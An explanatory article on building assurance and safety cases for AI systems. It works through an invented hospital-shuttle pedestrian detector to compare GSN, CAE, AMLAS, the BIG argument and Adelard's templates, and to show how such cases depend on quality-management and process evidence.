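# Assurance cases for safety-critical AI systems and the quality-management and process evidence they rely on

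## What are an assurance case and a quality management system?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The property might be security, or fairness if an AI system makes decisions about people. If the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025) uses "assurance" to mean grounds for justified confidence in a claim.

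The context of an assurance case matters as much as the property being assured. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which covers safety only "for a given application in a given operating environment". A good case for a bus on a private campus does not justify running the same bus on a motorway.

Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the *Nuclear Installations Act*. Today, Condition 23 of each nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). By 1998, when Bishop and Bloomfield published *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, military systems, offshore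 oil and the railways also needed safety cases.

A quality management system (QMS) is the set of policies, procedures, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to control its work and correct its faults. A developer's QMS can cover everything the developer makes, whereas an assurance case is about one system. The following example shows why an assurance case tends to rely on a QMS.

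### An invented pedestrian detector

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries visitors around a hospital site by day, on a fixed route, at no more than 20 km/h. A camera feeds a neural network, the detector, which marks pedestrians, and the brakes act on its output. An encounter is an occasion when a person stands in the shuttle's path or steps into it. A miss is an encounter in which the detector does not mark the person in time for the shuttle to stop. The developer claims that on this route, in daylight, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.

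Engineers call such a figure a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when it is needed. Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many people step in front of the shuttle in a year and whether anything else would stop it.

The developer's evidence is a test record. Staff filmed 3,000 encounters on the route, ran version 2.3 of the detector on the films and found no misses. If the encounters were independent and the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no misses would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make that chance even smaller. The record is therefore decent support for the claim, at 95% confidence.

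### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim is the statement that needs support, the evidence is the set of records that supports it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Test reports alone are not a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation considers evidence to have no value until someone links it to a claim.

Top-level claims tend to be vague. One of the Office's examples is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years. The author then has to pin down "safe" and "current condition" in lower-level claims, which together should amount to the claim above them. At the bottom each claim meets its evidence, usually as a reference to a document. (The word "argument" has two uses here, confusingly. Some people mean the whole chain of sub-claims, others only the extra reasoning that justifies each link.)

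The Office contrasts this way of thinking with mere compliance, in which a developer follows a standard exactly but never asks whether doing so lowers the risk.

### Two notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this in the 1990s, and a group of its users published a community standard in 2011. These are its main elements:

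| GSN element | What it holds | In the shuttle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian encounter in 1,000 |
| Strategy | The reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller goals | Argue separately for dry and wet weather |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The record of 3,000 encounters |
| Context | The setting in which the goal applies | The hospital route, by day, at up to 20 km/h |
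| Assumption | Something the author takes as true without support | Pedestrians next year will behave like those on film |

Feakins and colleagues point out that a solution only refers to data or results and does not contain a claim. The person writing the assurance case still has to add a goal that states what the test record establishes.

The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer kinds of box, and its users pay more attention to the steps between them. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build their cases from five standard steps, called blocks. Concretion makes a claim more precise, for example by changing "the detector is reliable" to "at most 1 miss in 1,000". Decomposition splits a claim, for example into one for dry weather and one for wet. Substitution replaces a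 claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. Calculation works out a value, like the 5% above, and evidence incorporation attaches a record to the claim it supports.

Each block can carry a side-claim, which justifies the step. For the split by weather, the side-claim would be that "dry" and "wet" cover every day on which the shuttle runs, which a reader could dispute by pointing to fog. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side-claims out of their outlines to save space, but warn that a real case would have to state and justify them.

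A diagram can also make an argument seem stronger than it is. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls GSN drawings that were yards long. He had led the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe, although they had not properly closed or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. He worries that people using GSN start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then find logic to fit. He still thinks safety cases are invaluable when used properly.

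### What the test record takes for granted

The developer's claim is about the detector on the shuttle, but the test record covers version 2.3 and a set of films. Using that record to support the claim is a substitution in CAE terms, and it depends on the side-claim that the model on the shuttle is the one that was tested.

Suppose the network on the shuttle isn't the one that was tested. In the week after the test, an engineer retrained the network on extra footage, and a technician loaded the result, version 2.4, onto the shuttle. Version 2.4 may well be better, but nobody has tested it, and 3,000 clean encounters by a different model are weak grounds for a figure as demanding as 1 in 1,000. Assurance engineers call a reason to doubt a defeater. The change of version is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the support for the claim. Film of version 2.4 driving at people would be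 a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the claim is false.

The test films must also have been kept out of the training set. A network can fit its training footage closely and then do worse on people it has never seen, so a film from the training set is poor evidence about the next pedestrian. If 2,000 of the 3,000 test films were also in the training set, the other 1,000 would still count, but a detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through those without a miss about 37% of the time. Confidence in the claim would drop from 95% to 63%, although the results page of the test record would be unchanged.

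To check these two conditions, a reviewer needs different records: an identifier for the model file that appears in both the test report and the shuttle's installation log, and a list of the films in each data set. If the author leaves these records out, the conditions become process presumptions, which are conditions on the developer's processes that the case depends on but gives no evidence for. There are many other process presumptions besides these two.

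The author could add the records, but a reviewer could then ask who kept them and how carefully. Haugen, who works at the Norwegian certification company DNV, observes that chains of justification have to stop somewhere, and that people often stop at compliance with an international standard. He is less sure that they should stop there for AI, where a standard may exist before there is any good industry practice for it to reflect. He also says that a sound argument depends on acknowledged methods, reliable tools and skilled people, and a count of misses doesn't measure any of these. A reviewer who wants to know how well a developer manages its versions, data and staff would naturally look at its quality management system (QMS).

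### What a quality management system does

Most of a quality management system is routine work that somebody has to do every time. Document control means that everyone works from the current approved version of a procedure and that a reader can see who approved it. Configuration management, which should have caught version 2.4, does the same for data, code and models, so that anyone can find out which version a record refers to. *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2012) lists identification, change control, status accounting and audit among the parts of configuration management.

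The developer also has to know that its staff are competent and keep proof, such as training records or an engineer's CV. If an outside firm labelled the pedestrians in the films, supplier control covers how the developer chose that firm and checked its labels. In an internal audit, someone from outside the team checks whether people follow the procedures. When a fault turns up, like the 2,000 films in the wrong folder, staff have to move the films back, find out how they got there and change whatever let it happen.

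The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats competence, the use of contractors, auditing and review as fundamental to producing and maintaining a safety case. Before a plant reaches commissioning, the regulator may ask about the QMS used to produce the safety case. It also controls changes to its own guide, and published issue 7.1 only to remove web links, because changes to other people's websites might have caused configuration-control problems.

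Many developers also pay an outside body to certify their QMS against ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management.

### Product evidence and process evidence

Product evidence, such as test results or a proof, is about the system itself. Process evidence, such as audit, review and version records, is about how people made the system and the product evidence. Nair and colleagues made a similar distinction after reviewing 217 studies of safety evidence. They classified test results and source code as product evidence, and plans, change requests and configuration-control records as process evidence. One piece of work often produces both kinds. The 3,000 clean encounters are product evidence, but information about whether the testers were independent of the people who trained the model is process evidence, which is also how Nair and colleagues classify it.

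The 2021 report by Bloomfield and colleagues includes a real example of QMS evidence. A short statement near the front records that they did the work under the QMS of their employer, the London consultancy Adelard, and that this QMS is certified to ISO 9001. A table above the statement lists four versions, dated from 7 August 2020 to 26 February 2021, each with a review or issue number, and names the person who verified the report and the person who approved it. The approver is the first of the five authors, but the verifier is not an author. These records identify the version and give some reason to think that someone other than the authors checked the text, but they are not evidence that the safety arguments are good.

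Auditors can overlook this difference. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

### Repeatable and reproducible

People confuse repeatability with reproducibility. A repeatable process gives results within known limits when the same organisation carries it out again. Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result from the same description, data and code.

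The shuttle's developer could train the detector ten times on the same films, with different random starting values each time, and measure every version on a much larger test set. If the miss rate always fell between 0.2 and 0.6 per 1,000, the process would be repeatable within those limits. But no outsider would have reproduced the result, and none could if the hospital refused to release footage of its visitors. Alternatively, the developer could give a university the code, the films and the exact random seed. The university might then reproduce version 2.3 exactly, but neither party would have learned what the next training run would give.

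The developer doesn't need a very repeatable process as long as the shuttle keeps running the same frozen model, version 2.3, and that version's test results remain valid. Repeatability becomes useful once the developer plans to retrain, because a new version from a process with known limits will probably be similar to the old one, though it still needs its own test.

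## How is the safety argument for an AI system built?

The top claim of the shuttle's safety case would be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital route. One danger is that it hits a pedestrian the detector missed, so the safety engineers set a limit on misses, here 1 in 1,000. To argue that the detector meets this limit, the developer needs claims about the data, the training and the tests, with a record supporting each one.

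Engineers can borrow the upper part of an AI system's safety argument from older safety cases. The lower part is harder because nobody can specify in detail how a neural network should recognise a person. Developers instead supply example data, which must take the place of the detailed specification used for ordinary software.

### The six stages of AMLAS

A group at the University of York developed a method for building the lower part of the safety argument, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies all six to a neural network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The car is imaginary and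 its figures are illustrative.

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern, which is a section of a GSN diagram with blanks in it, using the documents, or artefacts, that the stage produced. For example, the top goal of the first pattern is "[component name] satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment".

| Stage | Claim | Main artefacts | How the pattern supports the claim |
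|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the component's safety requirements | Separate arguments for development and deployment, on the assumption that the requirements are right |
| 2. Requirements | The model, as developed, meets those requirements | Requirements in machine-learning terms; results of validating them | The new requirements are faithful to the old ones, and the model meets them for performance and robustness |
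| 3. Data management | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results | The data requirements are the right ones, and the data meet them |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model; model development log; internal test results | The model passes its internal tests, and the development approach was appropriate |
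| 5. Model verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers did not use | Verification data and their justification; results of tests and proofs | The verification was independent, and the tests (with proofs, where possible) succeeded |
| 6. Model deployment | The installed component still meets its requirements | Log of deployment assumptions; validation report; integration test plan and results | Differences in the platform do no harm, integration tests pass, and monitoring continues |

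For the stop signs, the engineers begin with the hazard that the car drives past a sign and into a junction without stopping. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they also work out how many correct detections the car's decision software needs. They end up with three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is on the car's path within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, because a car that brakes for nothing may get hit from behind. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

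Missing 5% of frames sounds poor, but the car gets several looks at each sign. If the frames were independent, the detector would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times. They aren't independent, since a sign behind a branch in one frame is usually behind the branch in the next, so the real figure could be far worse. AMLAS doesn't settle this. The scoping pattern includes an assumption that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements for the component, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for that to the safety case of the overall system. (The shuttle's developer avoids this particular problem by counting encounters instead of frames.)

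In the second stage, the engineers translate the requirements into terms they can train and test a model against. Hawkins and colleagues give an example similar to the shuttle's. At system level, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

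For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. It combines how many of the real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit. The model must score at least 0.90 and keep that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

A translation like this can lose part of the original requirements. Suppose a model finds exactly 90% of the signs, fits its boxes well and never raises a false alarm. It scores 0.90 and passes, although the car needs it to find 95%. On this arithmetic, a score of 0.90 would not guarantee the limit on misses. The pattern therefore has a separate goal that the new requirements are a valid development of the old ones, which the developer supports with expert review or simulation. Paterson and colleagues say the developer must show that the threshold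 satisfies all three original requirements, but they don't check this themselves.

The third stage sets requirements for the data under four headings. Data are relevant if they resemble what the system will encounter, complete if they cover the conditions in the requirements, accurate if the labels are right, and balanced if each class has enough examples. The work needed for completeness grows quickly as conditions are added. The stop-sign example has four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three light levels, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developer has to find samples of every viable one.

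The example is more useful because its imaginary data have several flaws. The images come from Germany, so staff have to remove signs that don't apply on UK roads. The camera was a different model from the car's, though it had the same resolution. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones. The argument for trusting the labels is that the labellers were trained before they started and that someone checked a random sample of their boxes. This process evidence directly supports a claim about the data.

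The developer then makes three data sets. The development team trains its models on the first and tests the candidates on the second. The third, the verification data, is for checking a model that the team already considers fit for release, and someone independent of the team must collect and manage it.

In the fourth stage, the team starts from YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, with weights from an earlier project on autonomous trucks. The team trains many candidate models, which differ because training is partly random. Several meet the requirements, and the team picks the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. It records these choices and the reasons for them in a model development log. In the argument pattern, that log is the only evidence for three goals: that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. A log written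 from memory months later would weaken the support for all three.

The verification images are deliberately hard, such as one of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the example, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the developer also has to argue that the car won't meet thicker fog in normal operation. A mathematical proof can sometimes supplement the tests by showing that no small change to a given image alters the output. But such a proof covers only the images in the set, and Paterson and colleagues say the techniques don't yet work on networks as large as many in industry.

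The last stage covers moving the model to the car's computer. There it runs on a lighter software library that stores its weights at lower precision. This may make the model less accurate, so the developer repeats the verification tests on the new hardware. This stage also applies to every later update. A developer who followed it would have tested version 2.4 of the shuttle's detector before deploying it on the shuttle.

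Monitoring continues after that, since some hazards only appear in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that sometimes gave a correct positive result but marked too little on its map of the tissue. Nobody had listed this as a hazard during design, and people went back to the hazard analysis after discovering it.

Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a sepsis-treatment adviser, a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a satellite wildfire alarm. Its developers say they still don't know how to define precise metrics for safety requirements or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. The method also mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

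### The BIG argument

AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places it within a larger argument. BIG stands for balanced (safety alongside other ethical concerns), integrated (social, ethical and technical claims in one argument) and grounded (in established safety practice).

This structure has an ethical argument at the top, a safety argument for each system below it, and an argument for each AI model at the bottom. For a model with one purpose, such as the shuttle's detector, the bottom argument follows AMLAS. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate argument about their capabilities.

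The system argument supplies what AMLAS assumes. Its top claim is that the system is safe enough throughout its life, inside and outside its defined operating context. For the shuttle, this would include staying safe enough when fog comes down halfway round the route. The argument also covers other protections, such as a second sensor that could stop the shuttle when the detector fails. With that sensor, the engineers might accept a higher miss rate than 1 in 1,000.

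The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. For example, a patient on crutches may cross the shuttle's path every day but never ride in it. Under justice, the author has to claim that nobody is in an unacceptable position, such as bearing risk without benefit. That could lead the developer to film more people on crutches, which changes the data requirements at the bottom of the structure.

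Habli and colleagues show how the levels connect using an AI system that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians had made large changes between consecutive doses in 3% of cases, and the AI would have made them in 35% of the same cases. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the model the relative change in dose as an extra input. After retraining, the rate fell to 8%. A reviewer can trace the clinical hazard to a term in the training objective, which is what Habli and colleagues mean by traceability. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a real safety case would need to include a justification for accepting it.

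They also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. People adopt safety cases because they look reasonable.

### Adelard's five blocks

York's method follows the stages of development. Bloomfield and colleagues, at the consultancy Adelard, focus on the reasoning that links one claim to the next. They drew five building blocks from a study of real safety cases and allow few other kinds of step. This restriction is useful because each kind of step needs its own kind of side-claim.

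| Block | Step in the shuttle's argument | Side-claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | From "the detector is reliable" to "it misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000" | A detector this good is reliable enough for the shuttle |
| Decomposition | From the whole service life to the first day and the time after it | These two periods leave nothing out |
| Substitution | From the detector on the shuttle to version 2.3 | They are the same model and behave in the same way |
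| Calculation | From a miss rate to a result of no misses in 3,000 encounters | The encounters are independent and resemble future ones |
| Evidence incorporation | From that result to the test record | The record directly shows the result |

Two of these side-claims are trivial, but the rest could easily be false. If an author draws only the main claims, all five steps look equally sound.

The templates are based on an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which authors try to make the steps of an argument deductive. A step is deductive if the upper claim must be true whenever the lower claims and the side-claim are true. For example, splitting the shuttle's service life in two is a deductive step, but going from 3,000 past encounters to the next one is inductive, and no side-claim can make its conclusion certain. Once the author has separated the two kinds of step, reviewers know where to spend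 their time.

Authors who use this approach also search for defeaters and add them to the diagram beside the claims they threaten. They can find defeaters by building a counter-case, an argument that a claim is false, or by inviting outsiders to look for them. Adelard held two workshops in the summer of 2020, one on requirements and the other on sensors and their monitors, with experts from the Ministry of Defence, the United States and Germany. A participant in such a workshop might ask who was in the shuttle's films. If 20 employees each walked in front of the camera 150 times, the developer has 3,000 encounters but only 20 people, perhaps none of them in a wheelchair. The author then has to add new claims and evidence, or film again.

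### Two legs for a sensor

Adelard's template for a machine-learning sensor illustrates these steps. It first separates the ordinary requirements, such as working in heat and damp, which bench tests can verify, from the claim that the sensor recognises objects well enough. Two lines of argument support that claim.

One leg of the argument uses evidence from trials. These range from fully virtual tests, through tests of the real hardware on simulated scenes, to trials on a test track and the open road. Virtual tests are cheap, repeatable and safe, but the scenes may be unrealistic. Bloomfield and colleagues mention moving trees and pedestrians who run impossibly fast. Real-world trials expose the system to unexpected events, but they are hard to repeat and their failures are hard to explain. A developer would probably use several kinds of trial.

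The other leg covers the development lifecycle and its verification. Here the author claims that the algorithm suits the task, that the data are adequate, that the software platform and tools are sound, and that the training process was good. The claim about training has three parts: somebody defined an adequate process, competent staff followed it, and it produced the right results.

A side-claim covers how to combine the two legs. The development history gives a reviewer some initial belief in the sensor, and the trials then raise or lower it. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side-claim "extremely important and technically challenging", and researchers are still working on methods for calculating such a belief.

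The two legs are less independent as reasons for confidence than they appear in the diagram, because both may rely on the same staff and version records. For example, if the shuttle's developer mislabelled its model files, the trials and the development history may both be about the wrong model.

### What the 2026 template framework changes

AMLAS and Adelard's templates work best when the developer can say in advance what the system is for and what it must do. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of generative AI and AI agents often can't do this. These developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. They may also build on a model that another company owns and can change without notice.

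Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. The claim can be that a system is safe outright, at least as safe as some comparator, safe within stated limits, or safe because it lacks certain abilities. The evidence is of seven types: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operational records, and studies of the model's inner workings.

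The largest change is in the kinds of reasoning allowed. Assurance 2.0 encourages deduction, whereas Lee and colleagues expect a mixture and want the author to declare which kind each step uses. Besides deduction and induction, they allow statistical reasoning, analogy with a similar system, and abduction, which means inferring the most plausible cause of a failure. This is more realistic for a chatbot, but the labels can make some weak steps look stronger than they are. In one of their scenarios, a new diagnostic tool is argued to be safe by analogy because it has the same architecture, data pipeline and safety features as one that hospitals have used for two years. They say that such an analogy needs careful justification.

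They then combine the types into four patterns, which cover hazards found during evaluation, comparison with an existing system when there is no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds. The pattern for changing systems fits version 2.4 of the shuttle's detector. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after an update. This claim rests on a formal change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version that finds no statistically significant decline, safety indicators that stay within bounds, and an audit trail showing that someone approved the revised case.

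Checking only for a statistically significant decline between versions can miss a real one. Suppose version 2.3 missed none of its 3,000 encounters and version 2.4 missed 4. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all four misses would come from version 2.4 would be 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The developer could report no significant decline, although 4 in 3,000 is worse than 1 in 1,000. Lee and colleagues use a better test in their pattern for comparison with an existing system, where the developer has to show with stated confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a set margin. That test would make sense for updates too.

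A safety case can also include a guideline-based argument. Its premises are that the system follows a safety framework and that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risk, so this system doesn't either. The deduction is valid, but the conclusion depends on the second premise, which an audit of compliance does not support.

### The pedestrian detector's argument in twelve claims

The table below sets out an argument for the shuttle's detector. The argument uses Adelard's blocks for its steps and takes several records from AMLAS. A claim with no record of its own depends on the claims below it.

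| No. | Claim | Supports | Record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the hospital route, by day and at up to 20 km/h, the shuttle's detector misses at most 1 pedestrian encounter in 1,000 | Top claim | | |
| 2 | This is true on the day the shuttle enters service | 1 | | |
| 3 | It stays true for as long as the shuttle runs | 1 | | |
| 4 | Version 2.3 misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 on this route | 2 | | |
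| 5 | The shuttle runs version 2.3, which behaves there as it did in the test | 2 | File identifiers in the test report and installation log; a repeat of the test on the shuttle's computer | Process and product |
| 6 | Version 2.3 missed none of the 3,000 filmed encounters | 4 | Test record | Product |
| 7 | The filmed encounters are independent and resemble those to come | 4 | Filming log, compared with a survey of people on the route | Process |
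| 8 | The team used no test film to train the model or choose between versions | 4 | List of films in each data set; log of test runs | Process |
| 9 | The testers counted the misses correctly | 4 | Second count by someone outside the team | Process |
| 10 | The developer used a suitable algorithm, suitable data and a sound training process | 4 | Model development log; staff training records | Process |
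| 11 | Nobody installs a new version until it has passed its own test | 3 | Change procedure; release approvals | Process |
| 12 | Staff notice changes on the route and stop the shuttle if the test no longer applies | 3 | Monitoring plan; monitoring results once the shuttle runs | Process, later also product |

The split into claims 2 and 3 is a decomposition by time, which Bloomfield and colleagues also use near the top of their overall case. The step from claim 2 to claim 4 is a substitution, with claim 5 as its side-claim. Claim 4 follows from claim 6 by calculation, and the figure of 95% confidence means little without side-claims 7, 8 and 9. Claim 10 is Adelard's development leg. It is not used in the calculation, but it gives a reviewer some reason to expect a good result before seeing the films.

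As in AMLAS, the argument assumes that 1 in 1,000 is low enough for the hospital. The justification for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole shuttle.

Eight of the twelve claims are leaves, where the argument meets its records. Only the test result in claim 6 rests on product evidence alone. Five leaves rest on process evidence, and the other two will have some of each once the shuttle is running. (The labels don't fit perfectly. A survey of people on the route is about the hospital, and so about neither the detector nor the way anyone made it.)

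The count has little significance, since another author might merge claims 8 and 9 or split claim 6 by weather. The test record also matters more than any other leaf, because the figure of 1 in 1,000 can't be derived without it, however many well-kept logs there are.

### What each method makes explicit about process

All four methods have some place for process evidence. They differ in how much of it the author has to write down.

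| Method | Process matters the author states | Process matters the author can easily leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Reasons for development choices; how the team generated the data; independence of verification | Version control; competence of the developers; who kept the logs |
| BIG argument | Why the developer chose and prepared the data as it did; confidence in selected steps | How the organisation controls its work in general |
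| Adelard's templates | Competence of staff; whether they followed the process; trustworthiness of evidence | Detail on platforms and tools, which need a case of their own |
| 2026 template framework | Change control; approvals; audit trails; traceability to versions | Which operational records are about the model and which about the organisation |

In AMLAS, process evidence enters mainly through logs. The patterns in the journal version include a goal that the development process was appropriate and another that verification was independent, but no goal for version control or for the competence of the people who trained the model. The example refers to a document as "System and architecture report 2.04", which implies that someone tracks versions, but the argument doesn't cover how.

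The BIG argument has more room for such questions. Small black squares on its diagrams mark points where the author should add a separate argument for confidence, for instance confidence that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. An author could use one of these arguments to discuss version control. Habli and colleagues list documented processes and configuration management as the last two of 18 methods for managing data, next to techniques such as oversampling, which seems low for practices that affect every record in the case.

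Lee and colleagues give change control more prominence than the York team does, which makes sense for systems that change every few weeks. However, they group audit trails and approval records with drift reports and performance logs. A reviewer of the shuttle's case would want to separate the approval records from the performance evidence, because a manager's signature on a release form doesn't show how often the detector misses people.

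Adelard's templates treat process most explicitly. They include separate claims about competence and adherence to the process, and they require the author to claim that any record used in the argument is trustworthy. An author could fill in all six AMLAS patterns for the shuttle without explaining why the model development log should be trusted. With Adelard's templates, the author would have to support that log too, perhaps with evidence about the staff who kept it and the configuration management behind it.

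## What does the argument presume about the developer's processes, and how is each presumption checked?

Adelard's demand for trustworthy records comes from a pattern that Bloomfield and colleagues use wherever evidence supports a claim. In an ordinary diagram, a single arrow would run from the shuttle's test record to the claim that version 2.3 missed none of the 3,000 filmed encounters. Their pattern replaces that arrow with two sub-claims. The first is that no misses appear in the record, which anyone can check by reading the results page. The second is that the record is trustworthy.

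Trustworthiness is harder to determine, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dividing it into attributes such as consistent, traceable and reliable. The shuttle's record would be consistent if the test report and the data folder contained the same number of films, and traceable if every result led back to a film and a model file. The developer would support these attributes with good process, competent people, configuration-management tools and adequate security. Security is needed because anyone who can edit the results file can change a miss to a success.

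They also want the claim directly above a record to be an agreed fact, with any inference from it argued separately. People who disagree about whether the shuttle is safe could still agree that version 2.3 missed nobody in the footage, though they would agree less readily that the detector is reliable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) similarly separates the measured claim, which the evidence supports directly, from the useful claim derived from it.

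A favourable record can be worth nothing at all. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the approach of that name, uses the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C:

(P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)) / (P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false))

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the script that counts the shuttle's misses has a bug and prints "0 misses" whatever the detector does. The developer would then get a record of no misses with probability 1 whether or not the claim was true, so the measure would be (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), which is zero. The manifesto applies this to a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test output is right. It concludes that test results have no value without evidence about the requirements and the oracle. That seems a little harsh, since most counting scripts work, but a reviewer who has to assume that this one works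 is relying on more than the test.

### Evidence about evidence

A log that links the test record to version 2.3 needs supporting evidence, perhaps a training certificate for the person who kept it, and the certificate needs supporting evidence too. Bloomfield and colleagues note that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive".

The same people usually keep all of a developer's records with the same tools, so most of the support for one record's trustworthiness also applies to the others. An assurance case can therefore present that support once, under a single top-level claim that its evidence is trustworthy, instead of repeating it in separate branches. A case for a machine-learning sensor can also put data quality, staff competence, the engineering process and trust in tools in a separate subcase, leaving the main argument to deal with performance.

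This makes the case shorter, but the shared claim also needs evidence, so the regress continues. A good place to stop it is a check the assessor does in person. For example, an assessor who copies the model file off the shuttle and computes its identifier doesn't need a certificate for the result.

Some engineers want a claim about confidence wherever evidence enters a case. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) uses a fixed wording for this claim, that the evidence for claim X "achieves an acceptable level of confidence", and requires evidence for it too. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues that a special confidence argument is unnecessary, because an author who has justified every premise and every inference has already justified the conclusion. This is logically correct, but the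 premises must include "the test record is genuine", which an author can easily forget to write down. The fixed wording is probably worth the clutter for the few records that matter most.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat basic quality procedures and configuration management as the minimum for trusting any system. Without them, nobody can be sure what the system is, which system the evidence relates to, where the development records came from, or whether those records are consistent with each other. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such general good practice in software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which engineers expect whatever the part is for.

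### Eight process presumptions

The shuttle's test record depends on at least eight presumptions about the developer's processes. Any of them could be false without changing the results page, and each false one would be an undercutting defeater for the figure of 1 in 1,000.

| Presumption | How it could fail | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested is the system deployed | The shuttle runs version 2.3 with a different detection threshold | Read the model and its settings off the shuttle and compare them with the test report |
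| Data and labels have a known origin | The labelling firm used careless staff, and some misses count as successes | Have someone relabel a sample from the raw film |
| Test data stayed separate | The team chose version 2.3 because it did best on the test films | Compare the film lists, search for near-copies and read the access log of the test folder |
| The tools worked | The counting script skips films that it can't open | Give the script some known misses and see whether it counts them |
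| Staff were competent | A tester accepts a mark on someone's shadow as a detection | Watch the tester score a few films |
| Reviewers were independent | The reviewer works for a manager who has promised a launch date | Find out who appoints the reviewer, and ask for a review that ended in rejection |
| Staff recorded failures and corrected them | An earlier test found two misses and nobody reported it | Compare the reported tests with the computers' usage logs |
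| Staff controlled changes | A technician replaced the camera and nobody repeated the test | List what is on the shuttle and ask for the approval of each item |

Another author might divide these differently or add to them. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, list poisoned data sets among their defeaters. An assessor who suspected that someone had planted bad examples would need a security specialist.

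### Tracing a result and rebuilding it

The most general check is to pick some results and trace each one back to the raw record. For film 1,846, the assessor would look for the line in the results table, the detector's output, the identifier of the model that produced it, the film itself, its label and the entry in the filming log. If 300 of the 3,000 results had a break in this chain, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only three did, the same sample would include one about 3% of the time. Tracing a sample is therefore a good way to detect general carelessness, but it will usually miss a rare mistake.

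The assessor should also trace from the shuttle back to the file of approved changes. If they start from the file, they will find only the changes that somebody recorded and will miss the technician's new camera.

An assessor can also ask the developer to rebuild the result from the archive. Someone sets up a clean computer, installs the archived model and software, runs the model on the archived films and compares the new results with the old ones. If a software library is missing or nobody can find 40 of the films, the archive is incomplete, even if the procedures require everything to be kept. The rebuild would normally use the archived model, because retraining could produce a different model even from a perfect archive.

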